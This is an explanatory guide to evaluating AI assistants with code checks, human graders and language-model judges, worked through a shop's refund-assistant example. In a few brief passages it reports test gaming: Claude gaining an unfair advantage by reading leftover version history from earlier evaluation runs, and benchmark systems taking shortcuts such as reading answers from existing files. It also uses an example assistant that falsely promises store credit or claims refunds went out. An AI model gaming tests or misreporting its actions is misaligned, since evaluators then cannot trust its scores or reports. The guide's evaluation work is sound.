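# Measuring prompts and AI systems with language model judges and human graders

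## What is graded, and the three ways to grade it

To evaluate an AI system, a team gives it a set of inputs and grades the outputs. When each input has one right output, such as the correct folder for an invoice, a few lines of code can do the grading. But systems that run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, write free text, and two good answers to the same question may share few words. People can grade such text well, but they are slow and cost money. Since 2023, many teams have therefore given most of the grading to a second language model, which receives an output and written instructions and returns a grade. This is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". The grading model is the judge, its grade is a verdict, and a person's grade for the same output is a human label. A judge can grade thousands of outputs cheaply, but it also makes systematic errors, which do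 not cancel out however many outputs it grades, so a team has to measure the judge's errors before relying on its verdicts.

### A refund assistant and its score

An online shop accepts returns within 30 days of purchase, and its support assistant answers refund questions by chat. On 14 March, a customer asks to return a kettle she bought on 10 February. That is 32 days after purchase, so the assistant should refuse, give the reason, and issue no refund. Her question and these criteria for success make one test case. The shop's collection of test cases is its evaluation set, and the share of outputs that pass is the pass rate.

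The shop's manager can first use that number to decide whether the assistant is fit to talk to customers, and an engineer can then use it to choose between two drafts of the assistant's prompt. After later edits to the prompt, the shop should use it to check for regressions, which are losses of something that used to work. For example, an edit meant to make the tone friendlier might also lead the assistant to grant refunds on day 32.

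These decisions call for different test cases. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes Claude, separates capability evaluations from regression evaluations. A capability evaluation starts with tasks the system mostly fails, which leaves room to measure the improvement from a better prompt. A regression evaluation should have a pass rate near 100%, so that any drop signals a problem. The release decision needs a threshold, and there is no standard one. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, leaves each organisation to set its own, because a medical diagnosis application needs a different level of accuracy from a general enquiry desk.

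### The whole system, more than once

The score measures the whole system, which includes the model, the prompt, the returns policy that the software retrieves, the tool that issues refunds and the code that connects them. Changing any of these can change the pass rate. Anthropic evaluates the model and its surrounding software together and calls the combination an "agent", meaning a system that acts through tools over several steps. IMDA recommends first testing the application as a black box, from the user's side, and examining the components mainly when the results are disappointing.

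One line of a prompt can measurably lower a system's performance. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line that engineers added to the coding assistant's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The line capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and most final responses at 100. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression in the evaluations they ran, and the line shipped on 16 April 2026. After users complained about quality, the engineers removed lines from the prompt to find the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop on both the new Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, which had been in the product since February, so the new model could not be the explanation. The company withdrew the line on 20 April and now runs a broad suite of evaluations for every change to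 that prompt. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* also recommends running evaluations on every change, but Anthropic's case shows that they need to be broad enough, since its first set missed the drop.

Outputs also vary between runs of an unchanged system. If the assistant handles the kettle question correctly on 75% of attempts, it has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of doing so three times in a row and about a 98% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. Anthropic recommends the stricter measure, success on every attempt, for customer-facing systems, because customers expect the right answer every time. Temperature controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, but setting it to zero does not fully remove the variation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a body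 of nine countries and the European Union), points to other sources of randomness, such as the way a provider batches requests, and advises several trials per test case.

### Code, people and judges

Code is the cheapest grader. It is fast, it returns the same grade every time, and when it is wrong an engineer can find out why. For the refund assistant, it can check the shop's database to see whether a refund went out, which matters more than whether the assistant said one had. Its weakness is that it can reject correct answers written in a form it doesn't expect. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks systems to reproduce scientific results, the model Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found, among other faults, that the grading code rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". With the grading and tasks fixed, and less restrictive software around the model, the score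 was 95%. The published figures don't show how much of the gain came from fixing the grading, but a team that trusted the 42% would have badly underestimated the system.

Human graders can judge things that code cannot, such as whether an explanation is clear, whether an apology is irritating, or whether an answer would mislead a customer who knows nothing about the policy. Their labels are the standard for judging the other graders. But human grading is expensive and slow, specialist subjects require experts, and two careful people sometimes give the same answer different grades.

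A language model judge falls between code and human graders. It can grade free text and unforeseen wordings, and a team can repurpose it by rewriting its instructions. It costs more than code, and its verdicts can change from run to run. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models each judge the same chatbot conversations three times under identical settings. The most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. A team cannot assume that newer models are more consistent, though they may well be.

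Anthropic recommends grading with code wherever code is adequate, using language model judges where the task needs them, and using people sparingly, to validate the other grades. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise asks evaluators to check automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that deciding to automate tempts a team to measure whatever a machine can score easily. With a refund assistant, for example, a team might check only the database, because that check is easy to write, and neglect the quality of the explanation, which is harder to score.

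Here is an answer the assistant might give to the customer with the kettle:

> I'm sorry, but your kettle is past our 30-day returns window, so I can't refund it. As it's unopened, I've added store credit for the full price to your account instead.

The shop's policy does not allow store credit, and the assistant has no tool that could add any.

| Grader | What it checks | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The database holds no refund for this order, and the answer contains "30-day" or "30 days" | Pass |
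| Person | Whether the answer follows the policy and would leave the customer correctly informed | Fail: it promises credit that does not exist |
| Judge | A short rubric (written grading criteria): refuses the refund, gives the reason, stays polite | Pass, with a comment that the answer applies the 30-day rule courteously |

Both automatic graders worked as the shop had specified, but the rubric had no line about promises outside the policy, and somebody had to read this answer to find that out. An engineer can now add the line, and the judge will probably catch the next such answer.

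Suppose, over many refund answers, the judge passes 90% of those that people pass and fails 70% of those that people fail. The first figure is its sensitivity (0.90) and the second is its specificity (0.70), so the judge passes 30% of the answers that people fail.

Most real evaluations combine different kinds of grader. In its guide, Anthropic describes an evaluation of an assistant handling a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks that the ticket is closed, the refund went through, and the assistant verified the customer's identity. A judge with a rubric grades the empathy, the clarity of the explanation, and whether the answer is based on the policy the assistant looked up. Anthropic also warns against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because systems often find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee.

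### One output, two outputs, and a reference answer

In single-output grading, a person or a language model judge receives one output and returns pass or fail, or a score on a scale. In pairwise grading, the grader receives two outputs for the same input and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes both methods for language model judges, along with the option of giving the judge a known good answer, called a reference answer, for comparison.

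Pairwise grading suits the engineer choosing between two drafts of a prompt. If the first draft yields the store-credit answer and the second yields "Sorry, the 30 days ran out on 12 March, so I can't take the kettle back", the second wins. Comparing answers can also reveal small differences in quality that a pass-or-fail grade would hide, because two answers of unequal merit can both pass. It is much less useful to the manager deciding on release. If both drafts promise store credit, the comparison still produces a winner or a tie, and neither result reveals that both answers are wrong. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 10 per question with five drafts to 190 with twenty. The order of the two answers can also sway a judge.

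Single-output grading scales better and yields a pass rate that a team can compare with a threshold, but its scores depend more on who is grading. Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise preferences when the judge model changes, so a team that upgrades its judge should regrade earlier outputs before comparing them with new ones. OpenAI says language models are better at discriminating between options than at open-ended generation, and recommends pairwise comparison, classification or scoring against specific criteria. A pass-or-fail verdict on a written rubric fits that advice, unlike a mark out of ten for "quality".

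A reference answer can be used with either arrangement, and in a small early test it helped a lot. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, grade two weaker models' answers to ten math questions. It graded each pair of answers in both orders, for 20 gradings in total, and accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14. The failures fell to 6 when the prompt told GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when the researchers had it solve the problem in a separate session and pasted that solution into the grading prompt as the reference. GPT-4 could solve at least some of the problems it misgraded, so part of the trouble was that the wrong answers in the prompt had misled it.

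In the kettle case, a reference such as "No refund, day 32 of 30, no credit or exchange" would have given the judge a good chance of catching the false promise. But someone has to write a reference for each test case and rewrite it when the policy changes.

### How the practice spread

Automatic grading of text is older than language model judges. BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, and ROUGE, introduced in 2004 for summaries, count the words and short phrases that an output shares with a reference text. Haldar and Hockenmaier say these scores work well for translation when several references are available but fail on open-ended tasks such as chatbot conversation. For example, suppose the refund assistant's reference answer is "You cannot return the kettle because the 30 days have passed." A count of shared words would rate the wrong answer "You can return the kettle because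 the 30 days have not passed" above the correct answer "Sorry, it is too late to send this back", because the first shares ten of the reference's eleven words and the second shares none.

Zheng and colleagues tried a language model in place of the word count. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories from writing to mathematics. Six models answered the questions, and both GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. The people cast about 3,000 votes. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. In a second comparison, GPT-4 agreed with visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena 87% of the time.

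The finding that GPT-4 agreed with humans over 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other, did much to spread the use of language model judges. It was a fair report of the data, but it makes the judge look more reliable than it is for comparing prompts. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with humans on MT-Bench 66% of the time and humans agreed with each other 63% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. GPT-4 still matches the humans, but human judgment looks like a weak standard. Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for lopsided pairs. The lower figure is more relevant to comparing prompts, because two drafts of one prompt are usually closely matched.

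Later papers question what such a percentage shows. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on MT-Bench and found percentage agreement 33 to 41 points above Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Their percentage leaves out ties, though, and chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared a judge's scores for the same summaries with those of two groups of human raters, and found a correlation of about 0.55 with experts and 0.04 with crowdworkers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that the human judgements behind such comparisons may themselves be invalid. Judges can still be useful, but the shop cannot assume that its judge will agree with its staff on refund questions as often as the 2023 figure suggests.

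### The order of work

To justify that figure, the shop has to work through a series of steps that depend on one another. It builds the evaluation set first, before anyone tunes the prompt. People then label a sample of outputs, carefully enough that their labels can serve as a standard. Next, the team writes the judge, checks its verdicts against the labels, and tests it for known faults: sensitivity to the order, length and style of answers, bias towards related models, and a tendency to pass bad answers. The team then combines the verdicts and human labels into a single estimate of the pass rate, and uses such estimates to decide whether a new version beats the old one. By then it also has the evidence to decide which grading the judge can take over and which people must keep doing.

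## Building the evaluation set before tuning the prompt

The shop should write its first test cases before anyone tunes the assistant's prompt, because writing a case forces people to say what a good answer is. For example, the rule "Returns within 30 days of purchase" leaves unclear whether a customer gets a refund if she asks on day 30 and her parcel reaches the warehouse on day 34. Two engineers may read the rule differently and tune the prompt in opposite directions. A test case with an agreed outcome settles the question. Anthropic gives this as one reason to start early. Another is that requirements are easy to turn into test cases at the start of a project, while a team that waits has to reconstruct its success criteria from a live system.

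For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. Thirteen had trouble defining what to measure or what counted as good, and 17 struggled to turn evaluation results into improvements. One described a team that scored how well answers were grounded in its customers' documents but had no plan for what to do if the score was 0.5. Nineteen interviews can't establish how common these problems are. A result is easier to act on when it is tied to a specific kind of case. If the refund assistant fails six of ten cases about counting days, an engineer knows which behavior to fix, though she still has to find out whether the prompt, the retrieved policy or the model is at fault.

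The first evaluation set can be small. Anthropic sees teams put off evaluation because they think they need hundreds of cases. It recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures, because early changes tend to have large effects. If a prompt edit raises the assistant's score from 20 correct answers out of 40 to 32, luck is an unlikely explanation. A gain of one or two correct answers could be luck, so comparing two similar versions takes many more cases.

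Practitioners disagree about whether to write evaluations before a feature exists. Anthropic recommends it and calls it "eval-driven development". Husain and Shankar answer "Generally no" in *AI Evals*, a guide based on teaching more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, because nobody can predict how a language model will fail and a team can waste effort measuring errors that never happen. They make an exception for rules whose success is clear in advance, such as the 30-day limit. The shop can write cases for day 30 and day 31 on the first morning, but it probably would not have thought to test for imaginary store credit until somebody had read an answer that promised it.

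### Reading outputs and counting failures

Husain and Shankar call the reading "error analysis" and consider it the most important activity in evaluation. The shop collects about 100 varied conversations, including the assistant's tool calls. Someone who knows the policy and the customers reads them and writes a free-text note on the first thing that went wrong in each, because an early mistake often causes the later ones. She might write "offered store credit, we don't do that", and leave the cause for later so she can read more conversations. She also notes problems the model didn't cause, such as a missing link to the returns form.

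Next she groups similar notes into failure types and counts each type. A language model can help with the grouping and search the remaining conversations for similar failures. Husain and Shankar want a person to annotate at least 30 conversations first, since a model's early guesses can bias the person's judgment. She stops when new conversations no longer add a failure type or change an existing one.

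Counting failures by type can show a team what to fix first, because a few types may account for most of them. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) describes Nurture Boss, a company whose assistant answers messages from people looking for apartments. Three types accounted for over 60% of the problems: awkward conversation flow, failure to hand over to a person, and rescheduling. The assistant correctly handled only 33% of requests with dates such as "two weeks from now". The team wrote tests for those failures and raised the success rate to 95%. It measured the gain with the same tests it used to fix the assistant, so the improvement for new customers may have been smaller.

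Reading first also helps because people discover some of their criteria only by looking at outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024), nine developers graded a model that extracted names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. Five of them added or reinterpreted criteria as they went. Two at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. The researchers call this "criteria drift". Some drift comes from learning, but a grader can also lower the standard to fit what the model produces. The shop should let its idea of a clear explanation develop during the reading but keep the 30-day limit fixed.

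### Close reading against volume

All this reading seems to conflict with Anthropic's developer documentation. *Define success criteria and build evaluations* tells developers to "Prioritize volume over quality", and recommends many automatically graded questions with a slightly weaker signal over a few that people have graded carefully by hand. An older version of the page says of human grading, "Avoid if possible." Husain and Shankar, by contrast, report spending 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their own projects, mostly on understanding failures. Anthropic's engineers are closer to Husain and Shankar than to the company's documentation, because they don't take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts.

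The documentation is right when the criteria are settled and the grader is reliable. One of its examples is a set of 1,000 tweets that people have already labelled as positive, negative, neutral or mixed, so code only has to compare the model's label with theirs. Adding tweets reduces the random error in the score and takes almost no extra work. But more examples don't reduce systematic error. If the judge's rubric doesn't mention store credit, the judge will miss the false promises about it whether it gives 40 verdicts or 4,000.

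So the shop should read responses closely at first, while it is still finding out how its assistant fails, and again after any large change to the prompt, the model or the policy. Once people have written the criteria down and checked the automatic grader against human labels, grading many responses becomes more useful than reading a few closely.

### Where cases come from

A team usually has some test cases already. Anthropic suggests starting with whatever developers check by hand before a release, then going through the bug tracker and the support queue. These cases reflect real use, but complaints are a skewed sample. A customer will probably write in if the assistant refuses a valid return, but will probably keep quiet if it wrongly grants a refund on day 40. Random samples of logged conversations catch the second kind of error, although a small sample can miss rare failures. Husain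 and Shankar therefore recommend searching the logs for signs of trouble, such as retries or very long conversations, and keeping some randomly chosen conversations in every batch.

Before launch there are no logs, but a language model can write the customers' messages instead. Asking it for "test queries" tends to produce bland, repetitive ones. To avoid this, Husain and Shankar first list the ways messages vary, which for the shop might be days since purchase, condition of the item and mood of the customer. The team writes about 20 combinations by hand, such as "day 31, opened, angry", and has a model produce more. A separate prompt then turns each combination into a message. Husain adds that the model should write only the customers' side, because invented answers would carry over its biases. He also says the team must check that each message triggers the intended situation. For a day-31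 return, the shop's test database must contain an order from 31 days earlier.

Generated test cases can expose far more failures when they target ambiguities in the prompt. Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, had a model write comments to test content moderation prompts, and used fixed rules to decide which comments the prompts had handled wrongly. When they asked for typical comments, 3.1% exposed a failure, compared with 63.5% when they asked for comments on which the current instructions were ambiguous. A team that generates only ordinary questions may therefore conclude that its assistant is nearly perfect.

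Synthetic questions can also mislead a team about which system is better. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia, 2026) tested a system that answers questions from a university faculty's documents, using 1,851 synthetic questions and 322 from a student survey. The students' questions averaged 6.8 words and the synthetic ones 15.7. The students' questions also concentrated on a few administrative topics and drew on 53 sources, compared with 165 for the synthetic ones. Configurations that did well on the synthetic questions did substantially worse on the real ones, and tuning on the synthetic set led to the choice of a slower search method. For the shop, "can i return kettle" is a more realistic test than a polite paragraph giving the order date and the condition of the box.

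Synthetic cases are useful for finding failures and covering rare ones, but they don't measure how often a failure occurs. Husain and Shankar also warn against relying on them in medicine and law, and for languages with little training data, where a model is least reliable at simulating a typical user. The shop should compare them with real messages as soon as it has some.

### Forty refund cases

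Suppose the shop has run a short trial of the assistant, and the manager has read 100 randomly chosen conversations and recorded the first failure in each. She might build the starting set like this:

| Failure type | Conversations out of 100 | Cases where a refund is due | Cases where no refund is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscounts the 30 days | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| Promises store credit or an exchange | 9 | 2 | 6 |
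| Gives no clear reason for the decision | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Says a refund has gone out when it hasn't | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Gives way when the customer argues | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| No failure (ordinary questions) | 65 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 20 |

The manager did not allot cases in proportion to the counts. Only three conversations contained a false report of a refund, but the manager gave that failure six cases because it leaves a customer waiting for money. Ordinary questions also got six, to show whether a fix for something else has made the answers to them worse.

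Half of the cases call for a refund and half do not. If all 40 were late returns, a prompt that refused everybody would get a perfect score on the decision. Anthropic had this problem when it built evaluations for web search in its chat product. The model was supposed to search when asked about the weather, but answer from its training when asked who founded Apple. Testing only questions that need a search would have rewarded a model that searched for almost everything. The team wrote cases of both kinds, and still needed many rounds of changes to the prompt and the evaluation to get the balance right.

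The most useful cases often come in pairs. The day-32 kettle pairs well with a toaster bought two days later, on 12 February. On 14 March the toaster is on day 30, so the assistant should accept the return and the database should show a refund. An assistant that counts every month as 30 days would put the toaster on day 32 and wrongly refuse it. It would also refuse the kettle, which is correct, so the kettle case alone would not reveal the error.

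The pass rate on this set does not measure the share of customers who get a good answer, because ordinary questions make up 65% of the conversations but only 15% of the cases. A version that passes 24 of the 40 cases (60%) may give good answers to well over 60% of customers. The engineer can still use the set to find faults and check whether an edit fixed them, but the manager needs grades on a random sample of real questions to make the release decision.

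### Testing the test cases

Anthropic considers a case good if two experts in the subject would independently reach the same verdict on it. The case of the customer who asks on day 30 and whose parcel arrives on day 34 doesn't meet this standard until the shop decides which date counts. The case must also include everything the grader will check. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found tasks in one of its benchmarks that instructed the system to reach a stated score, although the grading code required it to exceed that score. Models that followed the instruction therefore failed and did worse than models that ignored it.

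Writing a reference answer helps catch such faults. The team runs the answer through every grader, and if it fails, the graders are wrong or the case is impossible. A pass rate of zero over many attempts is another warning sign. Anthropic says that with the strongest models, this usually means the task is broken.

Even a careful team can miss these faults. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Opus 4.5's score on the benchmark rose from 42% to 95%. Running the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, instead of the benchmark developers' own agent software raised the score from 42% to 78%. Regrading eight tasks by hand and removing one that could no longer be completed, because its dataset had vanished from the web, raised it to 95%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from the change of software and one third from the repairs. The older Opus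 4.1, however, scored almost ten points lower in Claude Code than in the developers' software.

Some of the grading faults came from how the developers set the range of accepted answers. They had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within the range that those runs predicted. When all three runs gave identical numbers, the range had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as an error. Other tasks were so vague that an answer based on a valid interpretation could fail. Few people noticed these faults while the best systems scored around 20%, because those systems rarely got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form.

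Other faults had made the benchmark too easy. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) went through the logs and found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. For example, the system could read an answer from an existing file without running any code. A team that inspects only failed cases would miss shortcuts like these, so the shop should also read some of the cases that passed.

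### Keeping the data apart

Once the shop starts to improve the assistant and its judge, it needs to keep four groups of data separate:

| Data | Use | Effect of leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Cases for tuning the assistant | Finding failures and testing prompt edits | The pass rate on these cases overstates performance on new questions |
| Labelled examples in the judge's prompt | Showing the judge what passes and what fails | If the same outputs appear in a check, the judge can copy the grades from its prompt, and agreement looks too high |
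| Labelled outputs for revising the judge | Finding disagreements with people and rewriting the instructions | The judge's instructions come to fit these outputs, so agreement on them overstates agreement on others |
| Labelled outputs for the final check | Measuring the finished judge once | If the team revises the judge in response, it needs new outputs for the next final check |

The leak through revision is the easiest to overlook, because it can happen even when none of the outputs appears in the judge's prompt. Each time an engineer keeps a rewording because it makes the judge agree better with the labels, she fits the judge a little more closely to those outputs. Suppose that after 20 rounds the judge's specificity is 0.90 on those outputs but 0.70 on new answers. The shop would expect the judge to pass 10 of every 100 bad answers, but it would pass 30.

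Husain and Shankar suggest 100 to 200 labelled outputs for each failure type that needs a judge. Between 10% and 20% can go into the judge's prompt as examples, and the rest can be split equally between revising the prompt and the final check. With 200 labels, that could mean 30 examples and two groups of 85. They also want at least 30 passes and 30 failures in each of the two larger groups. A random sample of 85 conversations would contain only about eight false promises of credit or an exchange, so the shop would have to search its logs for more. Adding these failures doesn't by itself distort sensitivity and specificity, because the shop calculates one from the good answers and the other from the bad ones. However, using the judge's own verdicts to find the failures would distort the results.

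Splitting by test case is safest. If one answer to the kettle question is in the judge's prompt and a nearly identical one is in the final check, the data have leaked even though no output appears twice. Information can also leak between runs. In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the version history left over from earlier attempts. The refund assistant might find a refund from the previous run in the test database, so each run should start from a clean copy.

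The best protection for the assistant itself is to test it on questions that nobody has used for tuning. The CORE-Bench developers kept a private test set for this purpose. Nadgir and colleagues later tried 12 configurations of one coding agent on 19 tasks, mostly from fields outside the original benchmark. The configurations scored between 84% and 100%, which is good evidence that the high scores on CORE-Bench did not come merely from tuning to its tasks. The shop can run a smaller version of this check by grading a fresh sample of logged questions before each major release.

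### Old sets and full marks

An evaluation set goes out of date when the product or its users change. If the shop extends its returns period to 45 days for Christmas, the kettle on day 32 becomes a valid return, and an assistant that correctly accepts it would fail against the old reference answer. Recording the policy date with each case makes the outdated ones easy to find. After changing the set, the shop should run both the old and new versions of the assistant on it, because scores from different sets are not comparable.

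Teams should also keep adding new cases. Husain and Shankar report that teams typically review at least 100 fresh conversations every two to four weeks, with 10 to 20 a week in between. Lee and Kahng tested a way to grow the set while writing the prompt. Sixteen university students wrote moderation prompts, once in an ordinary editor and once with a tool that proposed hard cases, had them explain why the model's response was wrong, and added similar cases to the set. The researchers then compared each prompt's results with the student's own labels on 20 real comments not used in tuning. The F1 score, which penalises both missed violations and false alarms, was 0.69 with the tool and 0.56 without it. The tool also suggested wording for the prompts, so the improvement can't be attributed to the growing set alone.

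When a system passes nearly every case, the evaluation set is saturated and can no longer measure improvement. The corrected version of CORE-Bench reached that point, with one system at 100% and several at 97.4%. Anthropic points out that scores also become misleading as a set nears saturation, because only the hardest tasks remain and a large gain in ability raises the score very little. The code review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks.

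A saturated set still has uses. Nadgir and colleagues found that systems with indistinguishable accuracy differed in cost and in how consistently they solved the same task. If two prompts both pass all 40 refund cases, the shop can run each case five times and see which prompt fails occasionally. Anthropic moves such cases into the regression set, while Husain and Shankar would run them less often or retire them, starting with those that need a judge. The choice can depend on the cost of grading. A database check on the 30-day rule costs almost nothing and can run after every edit for years. A judge-graded case about tone that has passed every time for six months can run once a month, leaving the manager more time to read new conversations.

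## Collecting human labels that can serve as a standard

The manager's notes on 100 conversations describe how the assistant fails, but the shop can't use them to check whether a judge grades correctly. The shop needs people to label a sample of answers as pass or fail, carefully enough that when the judge disagrees with a label, the judge is probably wrong.

### One expert or several graders

The best grader depends on the question. Someone who knows the returns policy can tell whether the assistant applied it correctly, while customers can better judge whether an explanation helped them. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, recommends experts where other readers would miss dangerous errors, and end users for judging satisfaction. Crowdworkers, whom researchers hire online by the task, are cheaper but need closer checking. Experts can be very expensive,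 with oncologists charging up to $500 an hour according to *Metric Match* (2026). Even so, Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a tutorial for people who build web applications, recommends 30 labels from an expert over 300 from non-experts.

Using a single expert is fastest, but a judge tuned to her labels also learns her quirks. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people independently graded the same 60 outputs. A model judge agreed with the first person on 80% and with the second on 73%. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.44 and 0.15, where 1 is perfect. A team would have thought the judge fairly good if it had only the first person's labels, but would probably have rejected it if it had only the second's.

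Using two graders reveals such differences, and adding a third allows a majority vote. For the refund assistant, two graders are enough, the manager and the shop's support lead, because the manager has the authority to settle disputes about the shop's policy.

### Pass or fail, or a scale

In hamel.dev's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025), Husain and Shankar recommend pass/fail labels because graders using a 1-5 scale differ over what separates a 3 from a 4, choose middle scores to avoid hard decisions, and take longer. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) shows that scores can differ widely even when graders are well prepared. Its 15 graders had a rubric, a reference answer and half an hour of training, and two of them scored each answer from 1 to 5. The two scores were the same 52.2% of the time, one point apart 30.7% of the time, and further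 apart 17.1% of the time. Some of this disagreement comes from the scale itself, since five options leave more room to differ than two.

Scales can capture degrees of quality that pass or fail labels miss. If an edit turns many adequate explanations into excellent ones, the average clarity score rises but the pass rate doesn't change. A scale that graders use consistently carries more information per answer than pass or fail, so it can need fewer answers to detect a difference. Husain and Shankar also say that scales need larger samples, which is true when graders use the scale erratically.

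Agreement between graders depends at least as much on the question as on the answer format. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), two people's chance-corrected agreement was 0.96 on a yes-or-no check of the final answer. On three-point scales, it was 0.80 for the quality of a description but only 0.46 for whether an experiment fully tested a hypothesis. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) chose a format for each quality after a pilot. Its graders used a five-point scale for similarity of content and a two-point scale for whether a reply was reasonable. For style they used three points, because five had confused them.

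Several pass-or-fail checks can often replace a scale. Instead of scoring clarity from 1 to 5, the shop's graders could check whether the answer gives the reason for the decision, states the date the returns period ended, and tells the customer what she can do next. Each answer then gets zero to three passes, and an engineer can see which parts are missing.

### Reasons, guidelines and second grades

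Each label should come with a written reason. An engineer who reads that the store-credit answer "promises credit we don't offer" knows what to add to the rubric, whereas a bare "fail" could refer to the answer's tone or length. Chrome for Developers asks experts for reasons because the team will need them when a judge and an expert disagree.

The graders also need guidelines, which can fit on a page. The shop's first version might read:

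> The date of the customer's message decides whether a return is within 30 days. The decision passes only if the assistant applied that rule. Even a polite answer fails if it makes a promise the shop can't keep, such as store credit. The answer must give the reason for the decision.

Borderline examples make such rules easier to apply. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), adding short, concrete examples to expert-written criteria raised agreement between people and a language model judge by 3–4%. Agreement fell by 15–20% when a model rewrote and expanded the criteria, so the manager should write the examples herself.

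A small set needs a larger share of its answers graded by two people than a large set does, because the number of answers they both grade matters more than the percentage. For *UDHRBench* (2026), two annotators divided the outputs between them and cross-checked 270, about 6% of the total. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), a second person graded 475 of 1,200 outputs, or 39.6%. In a set of 200, 6% would be 12 answers, perhaps two of them bad, which is too few to measure agreement on failures. For a set that small, two people should both grade at least 100 of the answers.

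A team with only one expert can have her regrade a random 10% of the examples a week later without seeing her first labels, as Chrome for Developers suggests. This shows whether her standard is stable, but it doesn't reveal a quirk that she applies every time.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose the manager and the support lead each grade the same 100 answers:

| | Support lead passes | Support lead fails | Total |
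|---|---|---|---|
| Manager passes | 70 | 12 | 82 |
| Manager fails | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers, so their observed agreement is 0.80. But two people who pass most answers will often agree by luck. If they had graded at random while keeping their own pass rates, both would have passed 0.82 × 0.78 = 0.64 of the answers, and both would have failed 0.18 × 0.22 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

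kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.38

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Chrome for Developers tells teams to keep improving the rubric until kappa reaches 0.61. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) traces the custom of calling 0.60 "substantial" to a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch. This is only a convention, and it doesn't account for how much a wrong label would harm the shop.

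Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If both graders had passed the same 40 answers and failed the same 40, with 10 disagreements each way, observed agreement would still be 0.80, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.60. *Frankentext* (2025) attributes its high raw agreement and low corrected agreement to unbalanced labels. It therefore helps to read the counts as well. Of the 30 answers that at least one of the shop's graders failed, both failed only 10, which is a poor basis for teaching a judge to recognise a bad answer. The shop's kappa is also a rough estimate, because with 100 answers its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.60.

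For more than two graders, or when different people grade different answers, the usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha. It has the same zero and maximum, and a version for scales counts small disagreements less than large ones. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) required an alpha of at least 0.6 from its crowdworkers. When a batch fell short, the researchers discarded all the labels of the worker with the lowest competence score and measured again, ending with an average of 0.68. This removes careless workers, but it can also remove someone who read the instructions differently and perhaps correctly.

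People often disagree because they hold different standards, even when each applies their own consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale. Agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Yet when the same person rated a pair again, the rating changed by at most a third of a point on average, and never by more than one point. A clearer rubric can reduce this kind of disagreement.

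### Using disagreements to repair the rubric

The two graders now go through their 20 disagreements and compare reasons. The manager passed 12 answers that the support lead failed. Suppose nine of these said "that's outside our returns window" without mentioning 30 days, and the support lead didn't count that as a reason. The support lead passed the other eight, which the manager failed. Suppose six of these offered to "ask a colleague to make an exception", which the manager considers a promise the shop won't keep. The remaining five disagreements were slips. Adding two sentences to the guidelines, one requiring the number of days and one banning hints of an exception, would settle 15 of the 20.

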